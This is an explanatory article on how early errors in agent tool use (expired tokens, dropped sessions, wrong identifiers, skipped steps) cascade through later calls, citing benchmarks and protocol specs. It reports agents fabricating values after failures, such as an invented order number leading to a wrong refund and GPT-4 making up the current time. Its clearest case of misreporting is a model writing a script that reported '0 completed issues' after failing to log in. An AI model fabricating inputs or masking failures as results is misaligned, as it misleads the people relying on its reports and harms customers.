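# Cascading failures in LLM tool use: how early errors in sessions, credentials and identifiers spread to later calls

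## What is a tool call, and what is a cascading failure?

A cascading failure in tool use is a chain of failed or wrong steps caused by one early mistake. These chains occur in agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a system that generates text) to look things up and take actions through other software. A customer-service agent might search for an order, check the refund rules, refund the money and send an email. Each step needs something from an earlier one, such as a login, an order number or an amount. If the early step goes wrong, the later ones may fail, or they may run without error on the wrong order.

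### One cycle of tool use

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model, carries out its requests and determines when to stop.

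Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and the model has one tool, which finds orders by email address. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. All this text is the model's context. The program code behind the tool is not part of it.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that holds the tool's name, the arguments (here the customer's email address) and a label for matching the result to the request.
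3. The harness reads the name and arguments and runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation, under the same label, and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model, with the longer context in front of it, either issues another call or writes its final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the GPT models. One ancestor of this cycle is ReAct, a 2023 research design that alternates reasoning, action and observation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) finds that most current agents are still built on ReAct.

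In the basic cycle, the context is the model's only link between one call and the next. If the second call needs an order number from the first result, the model has to copy it from the context, and nothing in the cycle guarantees that it copies the number correctly or that the first result contained one. Harnesses can check the form of a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that ensures the arguments fit the format the developer declared, but a made-up order number can fit that format too.

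The model receives errors the same way it receives results. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is down, and the harness returns a line of text about a connection error, with an optional flag that marks the result as an error. The model then continues from that result. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a result is typically a string, which may contain error codes, and that the model will interpret it.

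### State, sessions, credentials and error codes

Tool calls act on systems outside the model, so even a well-formed call can fail because of the state of those systems. Five terms are common in descriptions of such failures.

- State is what is true in the outside system at a given moment. In an example from Anthropic's engineering site, an agent announces that it has booked a flight; the state is whether the database holds a reservation.
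- A session is a period of continued access that a server recognises by an identifier and can end. A shop's staff page that logs people out after thirty idle minutes has ended their session.
- A credential is a password, key or access token that proves the right to make a call, such as the key a harness attaches to every request to a payment company.
- An identifier is a value that picks out one record, such as order 48213.
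- A prerequisite is a condition that must hold before a call can succeed. A folder has to exist before an agent can save a file in it.

Many tools are web services, which report the outcome of a request with a three-digit code. The code 200 means success. The 2022 HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, defines the three failure codes that matter most here. A 401 means the request lacked valid credentials; the caller may try again with new ones. A 403 means the server understood the request but refuses it. The caller should not automatically resend the request with the same credentials, though the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials. A 404 means the server found nothing at that address or will not disclose whether something is there.

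The standard allows a server to answer 404 to hide a record that the caller isn't allowed to see. A 404 on order 48213 can therefore mean either that the number is wrong or that the number is right but the credential lacks permission to view the order. If the credential is the problem and the agent blames the number, it will start changing a number that was correct.

### An invented refund

In this invented example, Maria writes to an online shop to say that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. She gives no order number. The shop's agent makes five tool calls.

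| Call | What the agent sends | What comes back | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find orders under Maria's email address | 401: access token expired | Correct step, no result |
| 2 | Check whether order 48213 qualifies for a refund | "Eligible, 64 euros" | New error (the source) |
| 3 | Read the payment details for order 48213 | "Card ending 7731" | Inherited error (consequence) |
| 4 | Refund 64 euros on order 48213 | "Paid to Jonas Weber" | Inherited error (consequence) |
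| 5 | Email Maria a receipt for order 48213 | 403: order belongs to another customer | Missed correction (consequence) |

The first call was the right one to make, and it failed because of the token. Call 2 is the source error, the first wrong step and the one that leads to the later failures. It uses a fabricated identifier, 48213, which came from neither Maria nor any tool. A real order happens to have that number. If none did, the agent would probably have received a 404, and the cascade might have ended there, or the agent might have guessed again. Calls 3 and 4 are sensible steps in refunding an order, and they are wrong only because they use that number.

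*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the labels in the last column for a method of training agents. A new error breaks a requirement even though information already in the agent's context should have prevented it. An inherited error carries an earlier error forward before anything the agent can see reveals it. A missed correction leaves an error in place even though the agent can see the evidence and has a permitted way to respond. Call 5 is a missed correction because the result of call 4 named a stranger. A successful correction repairs a visible error, and the results confirm that the repair worked.

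Maria's case contains no successful correction. The agent would have made one if it had used its fifth call to cancel the payment to Jonas Weber and the shop's system had confirmed the cancellation. Just announcing a cancellation would not have counted, because Diao and colleagues give no credit for unverified repairs.

These labels differ mostly in timing. Diao and colleagues judge each step by what the agent could see when it took that step. In their example, a user asks for item A and insists on paying by gift card. The agent makes a new error by selecting item B, whose identifier is K72. When it then checks the stock of K72, the error is inherited. A result then reveals the mismatch, but the agent keeps using K72, and the same behaviour now counts as a missed correction. Later it switches back to item A, which is a successful correction. Finally, it pays by credit card, which is a new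 error unrelated to K72.

Some steps seem to fit more than one label. Call 2 in the refund, for example, could be read as a missed correction because it doesn't react to the 401. *Of Errors and Echoes* ranks the labels in order of precedence: new error, successful correction, missed correction, inherited error. A step that introduces its own defect therefore counts as a new error, whatever else it does. A call can still receive two labels if it affects two requirements, for instance by correcting the address on an order but wrongly changing the quantity.

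By call 3, the context contained Maria's message, a 401 and no source for the number 48213, so a careful check would have exposed the error. Diao and colleagues nonetheless treat the reuse of an unsupported identifier as inherited until the error becomes visible, and they assign no label where the evidence is ambiguous. That seems reasonable, because nothing returned so far had contradicted the number. Under a stricter reading of "visible", however, call 3 would be a missed correction, so the count of inherited errors in any log depends on how the term is read.

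### Where an error surfaces and where it began

After the fabricated number enters the run, the first error code comes at call 5, which sends an email. An engineer who searched the log for failures would find only the 403 on the email and the 401 on the lookup. Changing the email permissions would not help Maria. Renewing the token would have prevented the failure in this run, but the agent could still invent a number the next time a lookup failed. The engineer needs to examine call 2, which the log records as a success.

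An error in one run can cause a failure in a later one. In one of the logs that Diao and colleagues reproduce, an agent with a memory store is asked where the user began a career in 2001. The agent correctly searches its memory but finds no match, because it deleted the entry with the answer in an earlier session. Neither the entry nor its deletion is still in the context.

The model in that log was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, made a new error when asked to email "Mom". It wrote a call addressed to mom@example.com, an address nobody had given it. The test recorded the call without running it, so no email was sent. Diao and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not use them to estimate how often such errors occur. They did not examine the strongest current models.

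A cascade can also start with errors other than a fabricated identifier. In a review of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh and colleagues list seven recurring tool-use errors from the ToolScan benchmark: too few calls, repeated calls, invented tool names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong value, name or type. Any of these can be a source error if a later call depends on the result.

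### Visible and silent failures

Calls 1 and 5 in the refund failed visibly, each returning an error code. Calls 2, 3 and 4 were silent failures, meaning they went wrong but returned nothing that looked like an error.

Silent failures can also begin in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. In the paper's example, an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The catalogue's documentation gets one filter's name slightly wrong, so the service ignores that filter, counts everything that meets the other condition and returns the total with a success status (200). When Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes like this to 15 public research services, 11 answered at least one without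 reporting an error, and the worst count was 691 times too large. This definition is too narrow to cover Maria's case, where the shop's system correctly answered a question about the wrong order, but the two kinds of failure look alike to the agent.

Agents react to a tool failure much more often when the tool reports an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted one fault per run in simulated systems such as a travel-booking service and a file store. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure probably overstates how well they detect wrong values. The type of explicit error made little difference, with rates for a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument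 all within a percentage point of one another. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal and not to the content of a result. The six models tested came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, and none is among the strongest available today.

An agent can continue even after a visible error that would usually stop ordinary software. When a conventional program receives a 401, it usually raises an exception, which halts the program unless a programmer has written code to handle it. In Maria's case, the program would have had no order number to pass on, so calls 2 to 5 would never have run. The shop would have had a crashed job and a log entry showing that the lookup failed.

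An agent receives the 401 as text in its context. An exception in an ordinary program would leave the value missing, but a language model can always generate one. The model may apologize to Maria, or it may make another tool call with a plausible number in place of the real one, and the harness will run that call like any other.

The same flexibility also makes agents useful. Anthropic reports that when a call lacks a required argument and the harness returns an error, Claude will try two or three times with corrections before it apologises. In one of the Qwen3 runs in *Of Errors and Echoes*, the model tries to open a support ticket, reads that it has to log in first, and logs in successfully. A conventional program does this only if somebody foresaw the problem. An agent that cannot repair the fault can also stop and report that it could not reach Maria's orders. This honest failure lets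 a colleague take over, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contrasts this kind of recoverable outcome with silent fabrication.

Conventional software also fails silently. Programmers suppress exceptions, and cloud engineers speak of "gray failure" when components deteriorate while monitoring reports them as healthy. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) argues that language models add something worse, which he calls "fail-plausible" behaviour, where the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. His evidence comes from a personal assistant he runs, so it shows that this happens but not how common it is elsewhere. In one incident, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page (indicating a malformed request) with the material for the assistant's news digest. The model treated the error text as news and wrote an industry analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face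 that had not happened. The assistant delivered it as a routine update while every automated test was passing.

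## What happens when a session expires or a credential is missing?

Maria's refund started to go wrong when an access token expired. This is routine, because tokens usually stop working after a fixed time, which can run out in the middle of a job. The agent's next step should depend on why the server refused the call, but several causes produce nearly the same refusal.

### The life of an access token

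Many access tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, builds its login rules on OAuth. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a token's life runs roughly like this:

1. **Issue.** The harness sends a request without a token. The server returns a 401 that points to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The harness opens a login page in the user's browser, the user agrees, and the harness receives an access token.
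2. **Scope.** The token carries a scope, a list of rights such as `files:read`. The 401 can name the scope that the request needs, and the harness should ask for no more than the work requires.
3. **Expiry.** The harness attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it each time. Once the token has expired, the server must return a 401.
4. **Refresh.** The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for a new access token without another visit to the login page. The harness must not count on getting one. Without it the user has to log in again, which is awkward for an agent that works overnight.
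5. **Revocation.** A user or administrator can cancel a token early, for instance by disconnecting the agent from the account. The token is then invalid, and the server returns a 401, as it does for an expired one.

The harness does all this outside the model's view. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for tools built from web services, where the tool's code reads its credentials from a configuration file. This keeps passwords out of the context, but a model that receives a 401 error may have no way to renew the token. It can repeat the call, try another route or report the problem.

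### Four causes of a refused call

| What happened | Usual code | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never logged in | 401 | Logging in |
| The token expired | 401 | A refresh or a new login |
| The token is valid but lacks the right | 403 | A token with a wider scope, if the user agrees |
| The server dropped the session | 404 in older MCP versions | A new session, and rebuilding whatever the old one held |

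A 401 error alone does not show whether the token was missing or out of date. Under the OAuth standard for such tokens, the server labels an expired or revoked token as invalid and omits the label when the request had no token. A harness that passes the model only the words "Error 401" drops this distinction.

If a token lacks the permission a call needs, logging in again with the same scope yields another valid token without that permission, and an agent can repeat this until it runs out of steps. MCP servers should therefore return a 403 that names the required scope. The harness can then request a token with that scope and retry, but it should treat the refusal as permanent after a few attempts.

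Even a successful request for more rights can break later calls. Suppose an agent's token allows it to read files, and the agent tries to save one. The server returns a 403 error listing `files:write` as the required scope. If the harness requests only that scope, the agent can save the file with the new token, but its next attempt to read one may fail. The Model Context Protocol makes the harness responsible for requesting the old and new scopes together.

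A dropped session is easy to mistake for a different error, because the token still works and the resulting 404 usually suggests a wrong identifier. For example, a shop might store the customer's basket in the session. The agent adds two kettles, the server ends the session, and the harness opens a new one and carries on. The login still works, but the basket is empty when the agent calls checkout.

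### Sessions in the Model Context Protocol

Until July 2026, MCP had its own sessions. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server could issue a session identifier at the start of a connection, and the harness had to send it with every later request. The server could end the session at any time. After that, it had to return a 404 to any request with the old identifier, and the harness had to start a new session. If a request lacked the identifier, a server that required one was supposed to return a 400.

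The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removes these sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it drops both the session identifier and the opening handshake, so each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

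The argument for abolishing sessions in MCP was that server developers could not tell how long a session would last. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop programs kept one session open from launch until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed an old session after a disconnect. A server that kept a browser window open for the agent could therefore lose it after each call with one client and share it among unrelated conversations with another.

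Servers that need to keep state between calls now use identifiers called handles. For example, a tool creates a basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes as an argument whenever it adds an item or checks out. The handle is part of the conversation, so it survives a restart if the client saves its chats.

This moves the weak point from the harness to the model, which now has to copy the handle correctly. Alexander concedes that a model may get the handle slightly wrong, or lose it when the harness condenses a long conversation, but argues that current models already carry file paths and similar identifiers reliably. The proposal includes no measurements of this.

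Handles can expire too. The proposal recommends an error that names the cause, such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired", because the model can then create a new basket. A vague "invalid argument" typically leads to retries or failure. Servers are free to ignore this recommendation. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that developers can no longer rely on a session timeout. They have to decide how long a handle stays valid and make sure that one customer's handle never opens another customer's basket.

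Few servers seem to have depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, cited by Alexander, 90.0% did not use the session identifier in their own code and 2.5% stored application data under it. Those 2.5% can stay on the older version until they are rewritten, and a client that supports both versions will use the older one with them, so some agents will still encounter dropped sessions.

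The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still supports logins, but authorisation is optional, and tools that run as local programs are meant to take their credentials from the machine's environment. If a remote server requires a login, the client sends a token with every request, so any request in a run can be the first to fail. The July version also ties a client's stored registration to the authorisation server that issued it. If a service moves to a different authorisation server, the client must register again, even if nobody has changed a password or withdrawn a permission.

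### A token that dies partway through a batch

In this invented example, a snowstorm delays 200 parcels, and the shop asks its agent to add 10 euros of store credit to each customer's account. Each update takes 20 seconds. The harness fetches a token only at the start of a run, and the token lasts 60 minutes. The agent spends the first 10 minutes finding the affected customers, which leaves 50 minutes, enough for 150 updates. The token then expires, and update 151 returns a 401 error.

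At this point 150 customers have their credit and 50 do not. The shop has paid out 1,500 of the planned 2,000 euros. Every account looks normal on its own, and nothing in the database marks the job as half finished.

Suppose the harness now restarts the job from the beginning, with a new token and the customer list it already has. It can make 180 updates in the full 60 minutes before the token expires again and the harness starts over.

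| Customers | Credit after the first run | After one restart | After two restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 150 | €10 | €20 | €30 |
| 151 to 180 | €0 | €10 | €20 |
| 181 to 200 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Total paid | €1,500 | €3,300 | €5,100 |

The last 20 customers never get anything, however often the harness restarts, because the 200 updates take almost 67 minutes and the token expires after 60. The shop overpays the other customers. Each of their updates returns a success code, so the log contains one 401 per run and several hundred payments that look correct.

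The double payments happen because "add 10 euros" is not an idempotent call, so sending it twice adds 20 euros. "Set the snowstorm credit to 10 euros" would be idempotent, so repeating it would take extra time but wouldn't pay anyone twice, though the last 20 customers would still be left out.

Continuing from customer 151 avoids both problems if the agent can determine exactly which updates went through. This is fairly easy when a token has expired, since the server should reject the request before acting on it. It is harder when the connection breaks, because in the current MCP version a break in the response stream loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again under a new request number. If the server had added the credit just before the break, the customer will receive it twice unless the server detects the repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* tells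 servers to treat the break as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical, but stopping does not reverse a credit already added.

### Login as a prerequisite in benchmarks

Some benchmarks leave the login to the agent. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark built around simulated everyday apps, has the agent look up the user's password for an app, call the app's login tool and pass the resulting token as an argument in later calls. If the agent skips the login or miscopies the token, every later call that needs the token will fail. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard includes simulated ticketing and trading services that refuse many operations until the agent has logged in. The benchmark checks the state of those services after each turn, so an agent gets no credit for just saying that it opened a ticket.

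*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering benchmark, comes closer to the mix of credentials a working programmer uses. It tested eleven models on 100 tasks that involve connecting business software, such as a customer database, an online shop and a simulated Amazon cloud. The services use different login schemes, including passwords, signed tokens and access keys, and the model must read its credentials from the settings of the machine it works on. None of the eleven models is among the strongest available today.

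In one task, GPT-5.1 Codex had to find the completed issues in Plane, a project tracker, write them into a report and upload it to cloud storage. The benchmark supplied MCP tools that would have handled the login automatically, but the model wrote its own web requests instead, and Plane returned 403 errors. The model spent over 60% of an 83-step run dealing with these errors, trying wrong workspace names and examining empty responses. It never logged in correctly and finished by writing a script that reported "0 completed issues". All six tests failed.

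The model spent about 50 steps, 60 per cent of the 83, on this one obstacle, while its successful runs on these tasks averaged 44.3 steps from start to finish. The workspace names show the confusion described earlier, in which an agent with a credential problem starts changing identifiers. The final script did more damage than the wasted steps, because a manager who read the report would have concluded that nobody had finished any work. If the agent had reported its failure honestly, the manager would have known that it could not log in to Plane.

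Kottamasu and colleagues chose this single run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often credential problems end this way. They report that in 70.5% of successful runs, the model read the files holding the machine's settings before it started building, and in 95.0% it queried the services for the operations they offered. Either habit might have led GPT-5.1 Codex to the working tools. However, they did not test whether these habits cause success, and easier tasks may simply leave models more room for them.

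Session errors also occur when agents call tools from public marketplaces. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding et al., 2025) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 1,509 questions and ran the resulting calls against 87 tools. The paper lists "Session & Runtime Errors" among the most common causes of failure, alongside faulty arguments, service errors and empty results. This category also includes other faults that occur while a tool is running, so its size is only an upper limit on the number of lost sessions.

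In one logged message, a browser tool reported that it could not end a session because the session was not found. The server may have dropped the session, or the model may have supplied an identifier that never existed. The message is consistent with both explanations, and each would need a different fix.

The browser tasks also show that a call can look correct and still fail. Fan and colleagues scored each call on whether the model chose the right tool and arguments, and then on whether running the call produced the expected result. Qwen3-coder, the best model on browser tasks, scored 89% on the first measure and 29% on the second. Expired sessions may explain part of the gap. Another cause was a browser program missing from the test machine, which a better call could not have fixed.

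### A refused login that looks like an empty list

The failed Plane report relied on a zero that looked like a real answer. A service can return such an answer even when it has no bug. Many databases return only the records that the caller has permission to see. If the credential doesn't give access to any matching records, the response is an empty list with a success code. Like a 404, the empty list avoids revealing that hidden records exist.

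MCP's rules prevent only some of these cases. A server must return a 401 if the harness sends it an expired token, but the server often needs its own credential to reach the service behind it, such as the shop's order database. If that credential expires, the agent sees whatever the tool's programmer chose to return. This should be an error, but a hasty programmer might catch the exception and return only the data collected so far, which may be nothing.

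Even systems that report refusals do so in different ways. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer notes that under MCP a server should return a 403 when a token lacks a right, while OpenAI's guide for app builders has the server put login errors inside a tool result. The guide's example includes the text "Authentication required: no access token provided." A monitoring system that only counts HTTP error codes could miss that refusal, but the model can read the message, whereas an empty list would give it no sign that the call was refused.

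Ordinary code runs without error on an empty list, so a script that counts completed issues will print 0. That output passes any check that looks only at the format, and by then the cause is no longer visible. Kraishan found that agents react far more often to explicit errors than to plausible wrong values, which suggests that many agents would accept the zero.

The damage grows when a later call treats missing data as a reason to act. Suppose the shop's agent cleans up its mailing list every night by fetching all 4,000 active customers and deleting any address that doesn't belong to one. One night the database credential has lost its permissions, and the query returns an empty list instead of a 403. No address matches an active customer, so the agent deletes all 4,000, and every deletion succeeds. A 403 would probably have stopped the job and left the mailing list a day out of date.

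## What happens when an agent uses a wrong tool name or skips a required step?

An agent with a valid login can still make an incorrect call. It may name a tool or parameter that doesn't exist (a parameter is a named input, such as `email`), or call a real tool before its prerequisites are met.

Suppose Maria's shop has a tool named `find_orders`, and the agent calls `search_orders`. The harness has no tool with that name, so it returns an error, and the agent can try again. Now suppose the shop's manual requires the agent to check for earlier refunds before it pays anyone. The agent skips the check, so it doesn't see that a colleague refunded the same order yesterday. The payment tool pays another 64 euros and reports success. The agent then emails a receipt and updates the accounts, and both records accurately describe a payment the shop should not have made.

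In this invented example, the wrong tool name causes an immediate error that is easy to correct, while skipping the required step raises no error and the mistake carries into later calls. Research only partly supports this distinction.

### Names that do not exist

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and sport, and sorted their mistakes into the seven types listed earlier. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model never made the error.

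| Error | Example or meaning | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | Leaves part of the request undone | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated calls | Sends exactly the same call again | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Wrong argument value | Asks for workplace jokes when the user wanted food jokes | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Wrong argument type | Sends the text "True" where the tool expects a true-or-false value | 0.93 | 0.39 |
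| Wrong argument name | Writes `releasestart` where the tool has `startyear` | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Wrong tool name | Calls a tool that is not on the list | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Invalid format | Writes a call that the harness cannot read | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The test harness checked the format, the tool name, and the argument names and types before it ran a call. If the model used a nonexistent tool name, the harness returned a list of the real ones, which the model could use to try again. That list couldn't reveal a missing call, because whether a call is missing depends on what the user wanted. Missing calls were the most common error. For example, when asked for a film's details and where to stream it, GPT-4 looked up only the details.

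Models trained for tool calling invented fewer tool names than chat models such as Vicuna. The 13 models that *ToolScan* tested are all old now, and the paper is useful mainly for the terms it gives for types of error.

A wrong name could come from the model itself or from confusing input, such as poor documentation. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tried to separate these causes. They first read logs from ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use, and sorted the faulty arguments into five categories:

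- **Missing information:** the call leaves out arguments that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** the call adds a restriction the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
- **Hallucinated name:** the call uses a parameter the tool doesn't have.
- **Task deviation:** a value departs from the request, such as the region "US" in a question about Australia.
- **Specification mismatch:** a value breaks the documented format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

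Xiong and colleagues then collected 600 runs from each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. They altered the input in 15 ways and compared the new arguments with the original correct ones. The changes fell into three groups:

- **Documentation (six changes):** they removed the descriptions of required parameters, removed the examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, stated wrong data types, swapped two parameters' descriptions, or reordered the descriptions.
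- **The user's request (four changes):** they deleted the first detail, deleted the last detail, replaced details with complicated phrases, or added similar-looking noise.
- **Tool results (five changes):** they replaced field names with meaningless labels, put the prefix "ID_" on identifiers, rewrote field names in either of two common naming styles, or corrupted the format.

The table shows the effect of some of these changes. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

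| Change | Hallucinated name | Task deviation | Specification mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail deleted from the request | 0–1.3% | 41.7–58.8% | 0.8–3.3% |
| Wrong data types in the documentation | 0–2.2% | 14.2–49.0% | 20.5–24.0% |
| Two descriptions swapped | 0–3.7% | 6.5–21.5% | 0.5–3.0% |
| Corrupted format in a tool result | 0–1.3% | 3.3–19.2% | 0.2–7.3% |

Deleting one detail from the request led the models to fill the gap with a wrong value in about half of runs. The 15 changes tested had little effect on hallucinated names, which appeared in at most 3.67% of any model's runs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these names stem mainly from the model.

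That is plausible, but none of the six documentation changes renamed a parameter, so badly chosen names may still cause some of these errors. The highest rate was also only 3.67%, or 22 of 600 runs, which makes differences between the changes hard to interpret.

More than half of the failed runs showed several categories of failure. Every category except hallucinated names tended to occur with task deviation, and the link was especially clear for redundant information. For example, an agent that adds an unwanted limit gets back a shorter list and may base its next call on it. Hallucinated names may be the exception because they usually stop the call, leaving no result to pass on. These are correlations, though, and an ambiguous request could cause both failures.

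### Dependencies between tools

A skipped step matters when one tool needs something that another tool provides. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, built a simulated phone with 34 tools to test this. On that phone, sending a text message to a friend involves three dependencies:

- low battery mode off → cellular service on
- cellular service on → message sent
- friend's number found → message sent

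Each arrow means that the condition on the left must hold before the one on the right can. The arrows form a graph that fixes only part of the order. The agent can look up the number before or after it turns on cellular service, but it must do both before it sends the message.

Suppose low battery mode is on, cellular service is off, and the agent has the number. If it tries to send the message straight away, the run can go like this:

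1. The agent sends the message and gets a connection error.
2. It tries to turn on cellular service, which fails because of low battery mode.
3. It turns off low battery mode.
4. It turns on cellular service.
5. It sends the message again, and this time the call succeeds.

The agent has to work backwards through the dependency graph and then recall its original task. The user didn't mention batteries, so the agent can discover these dependencies only from general knowledge or from errors.

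*ToolSandbox* scores a run by its milestones, such as a changed phone setting or a message in the database, and accepts them in any order their dependency graph allows. A run scores zero if it triggers a "minefield", an event that must not happen. In one task, the agent had a tool for calculating the difference between two times but no way to find the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool anyway. It should have stopped, because no sequence of calls could have supplied the current time.

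*CostBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) states the rule for a valid call more formally. Let S be the set of data the agent has collected so far. A tool T needs a set of inputs I(T) and produces a set of outputs O(T). The agent can call T only if everything in I(T) is in S. After a successful call, the agent holds S ∪ O(T), the old data plus the new.

The benchmark applies this rule to travel planning. An agent might record the user's preferences, search for destinations, filter the results by availability and then by season, and choose one. The season filter accepts only the output of the availability filter. In one kind of failure, the agent skips the availability filter and calls the season filter right after the search. The tool rejects the call because the agent doesn't yet have the input it requires.

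By the paper's counts, ten models made 1,142 failed calls on 381 requests, and 1,093 of them (about 96%) failed because required inputs were unmet. The other 49 used wrong tool names or malformed parameters. The models made these mistakes even though the prompt described the basic sequence and included an instruction to check each tool's inputs.

However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made 979 of those 1,093 calls. GPT-5 made only one call with unmet inputs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none. Qwen3-32B reversed the usual pattern, with 19 naming or parameter errors and no unmet inputs. The best 2025 models, then, almost never made calls with unmet inputs when the tools stated their inputs explicitly.

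The failed calls often did little lasting harm. About a fifth of GPT-4o's calls were invalid, yet it gave the correct answer in 90.3% of the runs that reached the final stage, close to GPT-5's 92.1%. These percentages exclude runs that never reached that stage, so they understate the harm. Still, they suggest that an agent can recover from a skipped step when the tool will not continue without it.

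### Steps that only the rules require

Company policy requires many steps that the tool itself doesn't enforce. For example, a booking tool may accept a reservation even if nobody checked whether the room was free. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks with such rules in 59 simulated services, ranging from healthcare to online shopping. They wrote 234 tasks and paired each with seven kinds of user, including one who cooperates, one who leaves out details and one who is rude, for a total of 1,638 tests.

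A run passed only if the agent made all the essential calls in the required order and left the service in the right state. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 37.3% of the tests, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 36.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 35.5%. No model passed more than 45% even with the cooperative user. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these scores may understate what the strongest agents can do today.

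Yang and colleagues had a language model classify every failed run from four representative models. Calling tools in the wrong order was the most common failure for all four. Typically, the agent changed a record without first looking up the information the rules required.

The label "wrong tool order" is imprecise. It also covers runs in which the agent used a reasonable lookup tool that the benchmark did not accept. Some tools that appear only to read data count as tools that change it, so calling one too early can also trigger the label. These choices inflate the category. However, it also misses some ordering errors, because the classifier recorded only an incomplete task when an agent both broke the order and left out a required change.

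*MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written manuals, finds largely the same behaviour but classifies it differently. It reports that calls out of sequence are rare, while missing calls account for 76% of failed checks. If an agent issues a refund without looking up the order, *MANTRA* records a missing lookup, whereas Yang and colleagues record a violation of the required sequence. In both benchmarks, agents tend to act before they have read what they need.

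*PRISM* (2026) examines 35 enterprise agents and reports that four kinds of failure, including skipped tool calls, account for most of the faults seen in production. One agent went ahead without the required identity check. Another asked a customer why they were cancelling before checking whether they were eligible to cancel.

Training can teach an agent to act too soon. Developers often use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) describes a student that asked customers a question and, in the same turn, made a call that depended on the answer. Such an agent might ask Maria whether she wants a refund or a replacement, and issue the refund before she replies. When the student combined a question with a call, the call depended on the answer 87.8% of the time. This pattern appeared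 in 98 of 100 tasks. Another student, whose training also included tasks from the same benchmark, made no such premature calls in 800 runs, but this doesn't establish that the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

### Naming errors in newer models

Newer models make fewer simple naming errors, but they still make them in more complicated settings. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 322 cases in which ten hosted models called nonexistent tools or used undeclared arguments. The models invented tools mostly when they wrote their calls as unconstrained text.

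Some frontier models made no such errors when all the tools came from one list, but did when the researchers merged the tools of several MCP servers. The merged setup produced 154 errors in total. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, and in a merged list one can hide the other. An office assistant connected to email, a calendar and a customer database may face this problem every day.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports that choosing the wrong existing tool is now a bigger problem than inventing a parameter, which was less common across all the models tested. Grok-4 had a wrong-tool rate of 24.07%, compared with 8.02% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, but Gemini refused tasks far more often (24.56%, against 3.72% for Grok-4). Albayaydh and colleagues find that models are now fairly good at picking a tool for a single request but do worse when they must keep track of state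 over several turns.

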